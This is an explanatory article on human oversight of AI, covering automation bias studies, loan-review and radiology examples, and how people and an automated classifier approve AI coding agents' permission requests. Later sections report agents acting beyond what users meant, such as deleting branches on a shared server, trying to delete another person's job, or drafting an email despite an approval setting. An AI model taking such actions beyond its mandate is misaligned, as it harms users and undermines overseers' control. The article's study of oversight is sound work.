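# Human oversight of AI and the loss of human agency

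## What human oversight and human agency mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, judge its output, and can stop, correct or overrule it. Legislators and companies turn to it when an AI system takes part in decisions that could seriously harm someone, such as a diagnosis, a hiring decision or a loan. They assume that the overseer understands what the system produces, that the choice is still hers, and that she could find out if the system were wrong.

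In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a credit officer at a bank opens a loan application. An AI system has already analyzed the applicant's bank statements and tax returns, given him a risk score of 71 out of 100, written a half-page summary and recommended refusal. The officer reads the summary, sees nothing odd in it and confirms the refusal. Formally, a human made the decision, but that doesn't establish whether she understood the system's output, could have verified it or made a choice of her own.

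### Understanding, choosing and verifying

Those questions concern her agency. Human agency is the capacity to form one's own beliefs and aims, choose among real options and act on the choice, and it comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides agency, whether human or artificial, into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, attaching expected values to the options, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. The credit officer has goals and makes decisions, but she can learn little from refusing a loan because she never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

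Understanding a recommendation takes more than being able to repeat the score and the text that comes with it. According to a review of *True Enough*, a book by the philosopher Catherine Elgin, she holds that understanding a topic means having a suitable grasp of it, which shows in the inferences a person can draw and the ones she knows to avoid. Suppose the applicant's income fell for three months because he took parental leave. An officer who understands the recommendation can say whether those months were the main reason for the score, and whether the system wrongly treated the leave as a lost job.

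Choice requires options that make a difference, and lacking them seems to affect people's perceptions as well as the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These perceptions may be inaccurate, since people can misjudge what they know.

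The officer needs to be able to check the facts without relying on the system. This requires the bank statements themselves, time to read them, and permission to phone the applicant. She need not do this for every file, but she must be able to when she has doubts.

Understanding and verification both bear on what philosophers call epistemic agency, which means weighing the evidence for one's beliefs oneself rather than only receiving correct conclusions. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, takes this idea from Elgin and argues that a system that gives someone a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces her epistemic agency instead of supporting it. The loan refusal may therefore be correct even though the officer exercised no epistemic agency.

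Larson's *Responsibility to Reflect* presents Elgin's proposal that people should reason only from beliefs and principles they could advocate and endorse in a community of epistemic equals. Larson gives the example of two believers who hold the same religious tenet. One grew up with it and can give no reasons for it, while the other encountered it as an adult, worked through what it implied, and can explain why she accepts it. Two credit officers who confirm the same refusal can differ in the same way. If a colleague asks why, one cites an unpaid tax bill and the other cites the score.

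Some philosophers doubt that there is any epistemic agency to protect. Setiya (2013) argues in *Epistemic agency* that we believe things for reasons and change our beliefs over time, but that we are not active in believing in any further sense. According to Larson, Elgin answers that a person controls when she stops gathering evidence, looking at other perspectives or checking inferences. That control is probably enough for oversight. The officer may be unable to believe at will that the applicant is a bad risk, but she can decide whether to open his bank statements, and Setiya's argument does not apply to ordinary actions like that.

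Epistemic agency also has a broader sense. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term's meaning is disputed and borrows a distinction from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch. In the narrow sense, a person exercises epistemic agency over her own beliefs by questioning them. In the broad sense, she changes what others know or how they judge evidence. The officer exercises this broader agency when she reports that the system misreads parental leave, so that her colleagues stop running into the same error.

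None of this requires her to work everything out alone. She already depends on the applicant's employer and on a credit bureau, and Elgin (2025), in *Epistemic Ecology*, treats people as "agents, not mere observers" who nonetheless depend on one another for what they know. How much of the work the person must do herself is an open question. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) requires that she understand the limits of what she has delegated and be able to intervene effectively when the system reaches them. On this view, a formal right to approve or reject is not enough, but she doesn't need manual control of every operation. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) sets a stricter standard, holding that someone who only reviews AI output, without reasoning of her own, does not exercise epistemic agency.

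The stricter standard makes sense in education, where students are supposed to learn to do the work themselves. The moderate standard seems more reasonable in lending, because a bank buys such a system so that its officers don't have to redo every assessment. That standard still requires officers to do more than click a confirm button.

### In, on and over the loop

Oversight arrangements differ in when a person gets involved. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect, as the credit officer does. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Writers use "over the loop" more loosely. Most usefully, it means that a person sets the system's rules, reviews its results in bulk, and can change or withdraw it.

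| Arrangement | At the bank | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The officer confirms or overrides each recommendation | A wrong refusal before the letter goes out, if the error shows in the file | Patterns spread thinly over many files |
| On the loop | The system decides; the officer watches a live display and can halt it | Sudden changes, such as refusals doubling overnight | Errors that look normal, and harm that occurs before she reacts |
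| Over the loop | A manager studies the quarter's figures and can change the rules | Slow drift, or a group that the system refuses too often | The individual applicant, who already has his refusal |

No single oversight position is enough. Suppose a system is slightly too harsh on applicants from one town and recommends refusing 24 in every 100, where 20 would be right. An officer who handles five files a week from that town would see an average of one recommended refusal a week from a fair system and 1.2 from this one. She will never notice the difference, however carefully she reads. Among 2,000 applicants, the same fault produces 480 refusals instead of 400. An analyst with a sound basis for comparison would almost certainly notice that, but only after the extra 80 people had been refused.

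*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar division into at least three layers: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight by people who watch for a decline in the model's performance and retrain it, and compliance oversight that enforces regulations and contracts. The framework came out of discussions among researchers from several disciplines and has not yet been tested in a trial.

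They also rank the goals of oversight by how much each demands. In a handover, the officer takes the file because the system cannot deal with it. In error detection, she has to spot a bad recommendation and decide whether to override it. In what they call synergy, she overrides bad recommendations and leaves good ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. An officer who overrides freely may catch every wrong refusal and still make the bank's decisions worse, because she also overrides good recommendations.

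In Gaube and colleagues' framework, oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. In their medical example, radiologists who use an AI tool to read scans are doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits the results is overseeing it. By that standard, the credit officer may simply be a user, and a bank that counts her as its safeguard may not have assigned anyone to oversee the system.

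### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the clearest account of what a person needs to oversee AI effectively. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

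Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has an override button, but whether this gives her causal power depends on what happens after she presses it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's interventions by default. If her override merely sends the file to a queue where the original recommendation stands unless someone objects, she has a pseudo-option. If it requires her to write a two-page justification, the option is real but unattractive. Sterz and colleagues distinguish the two cases, but add that a person who fears she could not explain an override may not attempt one.

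Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would happen as a result. The officer doesn't need complete knowledge, but she should know which documents the system read and which kinds of applicant it handles badly. The order in which she sees information also matters. A judge who first sees a high predicted risk of reoffending selectively notices information that fits it, and a credit officer who sees a score of 71 at the top of the screen may do the same.

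Someone with the power to intervene and the necessary knowledge can still fail if she lacks self-control, which the paper defines as the ability to decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. Exhaustion and tedium both undermine self-control. The paper gives the example of a person supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's attention wanders. A credit officer reviewing her ninetieth routine file is in much the same position.

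The last condition, fitting intentions, means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. Malice would defeat this, but conflicting roles are a more likely obstacle in an office. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings, but can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files she closes has a similar problem, since every doubt slows her down. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but expects motivating and satisfying work to make good intentions more likely.

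On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, and oversight is effective when the overseer has both moral responsibility and fitting intentions. A bank that deprives its officer of causal power, epistemic access or self-control therefore loses its safeguard and much of its ground for blaming her, regardless of legal liability.

"Sufficient" knowledge means whatever suffices for the purpose. The term is deliberately vague, because a factory robot and an admissions system make different demands on an overseer. This vagueness is a weakness, since almost any failure can count afterwards as proof that a condition was missing. The list of conditions is useful for finding what is wrong with an overseer's job, but less useful for predicting whether a properly arranged one will succeed. Gaube and colleagues offer a better measure for that,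 which is how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To apply it, the bank would have to compare its wrong decisions with and without the officer.

### From a score to a chain of actions

What the officer has to check has also changed. A risk score is a single number. She can ask whether 71 is too high, and the bank can later compare scores with repayments, at least for the people it lent to.

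The half-page summary is open-ended text. It may contain fifteen claims, any of which could be false, and it may omit the fact that mattered most, which the reader can't discover by rereading the summary. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts chatbots with older search engines, which listed competing sources and left the reader to compare them. A chatbot combines searching, filtering, synthesis and explanation in one fluent answer. Because there is always an explanation, users can continue to believe they understand the answer while losing the ability to audit it. *Beyond Epistemia* notes that default instructions and conventions of tone also affect whether an output comes across as advice, evidence or command. For example, the same score could be reported as "Repayment may be difficult" or "Decline: threshold exceeded".

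An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as files, browsers and code. At the bank, it might request documents, query a credit bureau, write to the employer, calculate disposable income and send the refusal. Chai and Railton illustrate why people would want this with a driverless taxi, whose passenger names the destination but could not specify every turn. The freedom to form sub-goals and plans that makes an agent useful also reduces human control.

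Errors also accumulate. If an agent takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, with errors independent of one another, about 67% of files are free of error (0.99 to the power of 40). An officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot see which step failed, and one who must approve every step gets 40 requests per file. Some of what the agent collects may come from other agents. Marchal and colleagues expect such dependencies to grow, and one danger they list is that critical human review becomes obsolete.

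### Where the worry comes from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than these systems. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes a list the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 of what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at". He assigned improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment to people, and speed, routine repetition and computation to machines. "Let the system calculate and the human decide" is still a version of this division. It fits the credit officer's case badly, because the system now writes the summary and proposes the judgment, while she is left to watch for rare mistakes.

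In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people the hardest part of the job, because designers automate what they know how to automate and the operator has to do the rest and monitor the machine. Sterz and colleagues add that organisations often bring in AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee it. If a bank's system settles the easy loan applications, for example, the loan officer gets the ones with missing payslips, foreign income or a divorce halfway through the tax year. The bank also expects her to notice when the system gets an easy one wrong.

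## Why people miss a machine's errors

A credit officer who is supposed to notice an AI system's mistakes can fail in two ways. She makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for example by confirming a refusal the system recommended because it misclassified parental leave as job loss. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example by approving a loan based on a forged payslip that triggered no warning. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on its lack of a warning, despite other available evidence.

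*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes real cases of both kinds. In 2016, in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, died. In Britain, a faulty Post Office accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system did not use AI, but the people who relied on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the accounts were wrong.

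### Eighty students and a flight simulator

Cases like these cannot show whether the same people would have done better without the machine. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 1999, in which half of the participants had no machine to rely on. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, describes how 80 undergraduates completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

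In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but her mean implies 59%.) Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. All but one student followed at least one wrong instruction.

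The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so human monitoring added less than one correct response in 100 to what the aid could have achieved alone, even though the students also had perfectly accurate instruments.

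The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Feeling that the aid had taken over part of the job was a better predictor of errors. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up study with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs who shared the monitoring made about as many errors as students who worked alone.

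The participants were students with ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, and the aid failed far more often than a bank or an airline would tolerate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals. The comparison is still unusually clean because both groups faced the same events and the correct answer was always on the screen.

### How checking breaks down

Part of the explanation is that tracking the target with the joystick took constant attention. Checking the gauges drew attention away from that task, and once the aid had announced most gauge events correctly, checking rarely revealed anything new. Psychologists call this complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's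 attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. They saw it as overlapping with automation bias, since both depend on where attention goes. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) cite this account but caution that technical, psychological, social and normative causes can interact, which makes the bias hard to combat.

Complacency can develop even in people who know they should pay attention. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot shortly before the 2016 crash. He had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while "immersed in emails or calls", though he added that he knew this was not a recommended use. Similarly, the credit officer still reads every summary but opens fewer of the bank statements behind them. People who answer repeated permission requests from an AI agent may also become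 less attentive, which is known as approval fatigue.

Even if she opens the statements, the score can still anchor her judgment by drawing her attention to whatever fits it, much as a risk prediction does for a judge. Without the score, she might have asked why the applicant's income returned to normal in the fourth month. Skitka distinguishes between people who act without looking for other evidence and people who notice it but discount it in favor of the machine. Making the statements easier to open would help the first group but do little for the second.

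Errors also become harder to recognize when they are rare. Suppose something looks odd in 80% of the files the system gets wrong and in 10% of those it gets right. If the system is wrong on one file in five, it is wrong on two out of three odd-looking files, so they are worth checking. If it is wrong on one file in 200, it is wrong on only about 4% of odd-looking files. The officer will learn, correctly, that odd files are usually fine. She will then stop only for stranger files and miss some of the errors.

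Time pressure makes people even less likely to check a machine's output properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 60% of errors, a bank spends about 14 hours on checking for each error it catches when the system is wrong 2% of the time, and about 56 hours when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. A manager who measures work by the number of files closed will see long delays and little benefit. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, workload and stress can strengthen or weaken automation bias, so haste is not always harmful, but a reviewer with five minutes per file probably can't do a ten-minute check.

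An officer who checks less finds fewer errors, so the system looks more reliable to her than it is, which gives her a reason to check even less. Without an outside record of the system's mistakes, nothing in her own experience would correct this impression.

### What happens with radiologists and physicians

The best recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

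| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was incorrect, even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale.

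These are errors of commission, and the drop is alarming, but it does not show how often radiologists miss errors in a hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The figures also compare images with right and wrong suggestions, rather than assisted and unassisted reading, so part of the gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave.

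Some of the deference was also arguably reasonable. Someone who began with no opinion of the system and took its first ten correct suggestions as a fair sample would expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by Laplace's rule of succession). It was right on 70% of the images that followed. The radiologists had less reason to distrust their aid than Skitka's students had, because the students knew that their gauges were infallible.

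In an eye-tracking study of errors of omission described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers also showed fewer fixations and shorter gazes on these cases. This fits the attentional account well, since the missing prompts apparently led readers to look less closely than they would have on their own. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

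Test sets that contain far more cancers than ordinary screening make it difficult to learn about rare errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases to study how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. In ordinary screening, readers find about five cancers per 1,000 women. Researchers enrich their samples because they would otherwise need thousands of images to observe a handful of errors. But a reader who expects cancer in half of the cases is in a different state of mind from one who expects it in about one case in 200.

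Automation bias also affects work with text. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so the training did not make them immune to the errors. It is unclear from this trial whether the training reduced the errors' effect, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

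In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. On this evidence, automation bias may largely reflect how people take advice when they are unsure, whether it comes from a machine or a person. The main difference is that an AI system advises on far more cases than a persuasive colleague does, and repeats the same error in all of them.

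Studies that measured overall results provide the best evidence that AI assistance can prevent more errors than automation bias causes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. If they were right, the bias caused wrong answers on fewer than two scans in 100, while the overall error rate fell by about nine percentage points.

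A larger test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The most relevant figure is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include those the readers missed. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, this rate should have been higher with AI. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

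The radiologists in MASAI may have had automation bias, but the trial shows that any such bias did not outweigh what the system contributed, at least over the period of the trial, which did not measure deaths from breast cancer. MASAI also tested AI on detection, a favorable kind of task. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in detection because a radiologist can easily inspect a marked region, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the view of Gaube and colleagues that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. Checking the loan summary is more like checking a written diagnosis than inspecting a marked region.

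### How many errors get through

The practical question for a bank or a hospital is how many errors remain after a person has checked. A simple formula gives the answer:

**errors that slip through = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of any real system.

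| Outputs | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The system in the second row makes a quarter as many errors as the one in the first, but the reviewer is half as vigilant. Fewer errors get through, so the customers are better off, but the reviewer is much less useful. She used to catch one error in every 83 outputs and now catches one in every 667. The better system with no reviewer would let through five errors per 1,000, fewer than the weaker system with a fairly attentive reviewer.

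A more accurate system costs less to use per decision, so the bank may use it for more decisions, as in the third row. With ten times the volume, 35 errors get through, more than four times as many as at the start. The total is already back to its starting level at about 2,300 outputs. Whether better AI reduces the total number of errors therefore depends on how much more people use it. Customers may reasonably care about their own risk of an error, which has fallen, while a regulator or an insurer has to care about the total.

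The formula treats the error rate and the detection rate as separate numbers, but they are probably linked. People check less when errors are rarer. Improvements to a system may also remove the obvious errors first, leaving the reviewer with the ones that look most like correct answers. If detection had stayed at 60% in the second row, two errors would have got through instead of 3.5. Someone who uses the old detection rate to plan for a new system will be too optimistic.

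Comparing error rates also ignores how serious each error is. Eight small mistakes in interest rates may do less harm than one wrongful foreclosure. A bank may not know either error rate, because for many decisions, as Laux and Ruschemeier observe, it is difficult or even impossible to identify the true outcome that an unbiased person would have reached. A bank can count how often its officers override the system, but a low count could equally mean that the system is excellent or that the officers are inattentive.

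### When people reject correct advice

A reviewer can also reject output that is right. Researchers call this underreliance, whereas overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. The EU's AI Act names automation bias but no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier mention others that could affect an overseer, including algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system, in which bias against an automated system caused harm.

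To include these mistakes, we need to add a term to the formula. Suppose the more accurate system again produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 0.5%, and the reviewer catches 30% of the errors. If she also wrongly overrides 1% of the 995 correct outputs, she adds about ten errors to the 3.5 she misses. The total is about 13.5, compared with five if she had left the system alone. To reduce the total, she would have to override fewer than about 0.15% of correct outputs. With the weaker system, which is wrong 2% of the time, she could override up to about 1.2% of them and still reduce the total. A reviewer who intervenes on a hunch can therefore make fewer wrong overrides of a more accurate system before she does more harm than good.

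People sometimes have good reasons for ignoring a machine. Sánchez describes a 2021 evaluation of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, across 38,455 hospitalizations. About 88% of the model's alerts were false alarms. The evaluation did not measure how clinicians responded, but one who learned to disregard the alerts would usually have been right, and would have dismissed a real case about one time in eight. Assuming that a patient without an alert did not have sepsis would also have been dangerous, since the model missed two-thirds of cases.

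Ignoring a machine is harder to defend when it is usually right. In a randomized trial of GPT-4, a model from 2023, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may have written poor prompts, but the trial tested neither explanation. In other settings, people adopt chatbots' answers with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, so neither dismissing a machine's answers nor accepting them too readily is universal.

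Deferring can therefore be the rational choice. Suppose the credit officer, working alone, would judge 90% of applications correctly, the system judges 98% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 12 files in 100, and the system will be right on roughly ten of those. The officer will make better decisions by always deferring than by relying on her own judgment, but she will then catch none of the system's errors and be of no use as a check.

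Her review is useful on files where she has information the system lacks. If the applicant told her on the phone that he had just returned from parental leave, the system's 98% accuracy on other people's applications is a poor reason to confirm the refusal.

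## Approving the actions of AI agents

A person overseeing an AI agent has to make decisions while the work is still going on, whereas a credit officer reviewing a recommendation judges finished work. Before a step that could do damage, such as deleting a file or sending a letter, the agent pauses, shows what it is about to do and waits for the person to allow or refuse it. In theory this is the strictest kind of oversight, because a human makes many decisions in a single task. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from programming, where people adopted agents early.

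### What a permission request shows

Claude Code, a programming agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, is the best-documented example. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, writes code and runs commands on her computer. In its manual mode, it can read and search files without approval but must ask before it runs a command or changes a file. She can allow the step, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about steps of that kind.

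Users can rarely tell from an agent's command alone whether they should allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The command fitted the request, but the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user told the agent to cancel his job, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. To judge either command, the user has to remember what he asked for and know how the agent chose what to delete and whether anyone could undo the deletion.

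At the bank, too, "Send email to employer" looks routine, but the officer should refuse it if the applicant never agreed to the contact or if the payslips already answer the question. Steps that are harmless alone can also be harmful in sequence. The agent's job includes reading an applicant's bank statements and using an outside translation service, but if it reads the statements at step 12 and uses the service at step 30, it may have sent the statements to outsiders. An officer who looked only at step 30 would see only a request to translate a document.

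People try to judge an agent's steps against the plan. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About two-thirds of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. But their knowledge of the plan is patchy. About 73% of the survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% also had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved a step and then watched the agent do something unexpected.

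How often an agent asks for approval depends on the product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users mostly had to choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer that they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, while its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no such settings. When Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the system still created an email draft without asking, so users who choose to approve every action may not see all of them.

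### A reviewer's hour

Suppose a reviewer supervises ten agents, and each asks for permission 12 times an hour. At 30 seconds each, the 120 requests fill the whole hour, leaving her no time for her own work or for anything the requests don't mention. She also switches to a different agent's task every half minute, so in those 30 seconds she has to recall what that agent was doing and judge the step. If she needs two minutes to do this properly, she can supervise only two agents, with 12 minutes to spare. She could get through all ten agents' requests in six minutes by glancing at each one for three seconds.

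The figures are invented, but people do feel tempted to approve requests quickly. Her employer gets the work of ten agents whether or not she checks carefully, and dangerous requests are so rare that three seconds will nearly always seem to have been enough. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that careful approval defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

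Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers one permission request after another. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, a sign of approval fatigue, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their own diligence. But three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do this reliably, they could approve most requests and still judge the important ones well.

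### What Claude Code's users approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither number measures how many prompts users should have refused. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The approval rate could have risen because the agent proposed fewer bad steps, because users paid less attention, or both. The rate also excludes requests that users have arranged not to see. By June, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to allow certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

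Experience seems to make people more willing to let agents act without approving each step. New users give the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to an Anthropic study of February 2026 reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that people with around ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step beforehand to intervening when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from in the loop to on the loop. The comparison may partly reflect who keeps using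 agents, since people who disliked working with one had probably given up long before their 750th session.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped reading. Users see a plan once, in prose, while they still have their own idea of how to do the job. A plan also gives them something to disagree with, which a single command often doesn't. Many rejections, though, presumably mean only that the user wants the job done another way, not that they have spotted a danger.

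### One dangerous command

To measure whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic ran a study in which it knew which requests were dangerous. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who understood it to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed.

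The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier, an AI model that decides whether to let an action through, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
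| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers added so little because they caught only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Their detection rate also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they missed more than four in five even when they were fresh. Perhaps they were already in the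 habit of clicking through prompts, didn't recognize the danger, or saw no reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility limits what we can conclude from the 13.6%. A programmer whose own database is at stake may check more carefully, just as a radiologist may when there is a real patient. Each tester was also shown only one dangerous command, and the researchers chose clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier should find easiest to catch. The gap between 14% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it, but they could narrow it considerably.

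### Automated approval

Anthropic published the test in the announcement that made automated approval the default. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise, and in October the company said it would do the same in most Claude apps. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more units of code.

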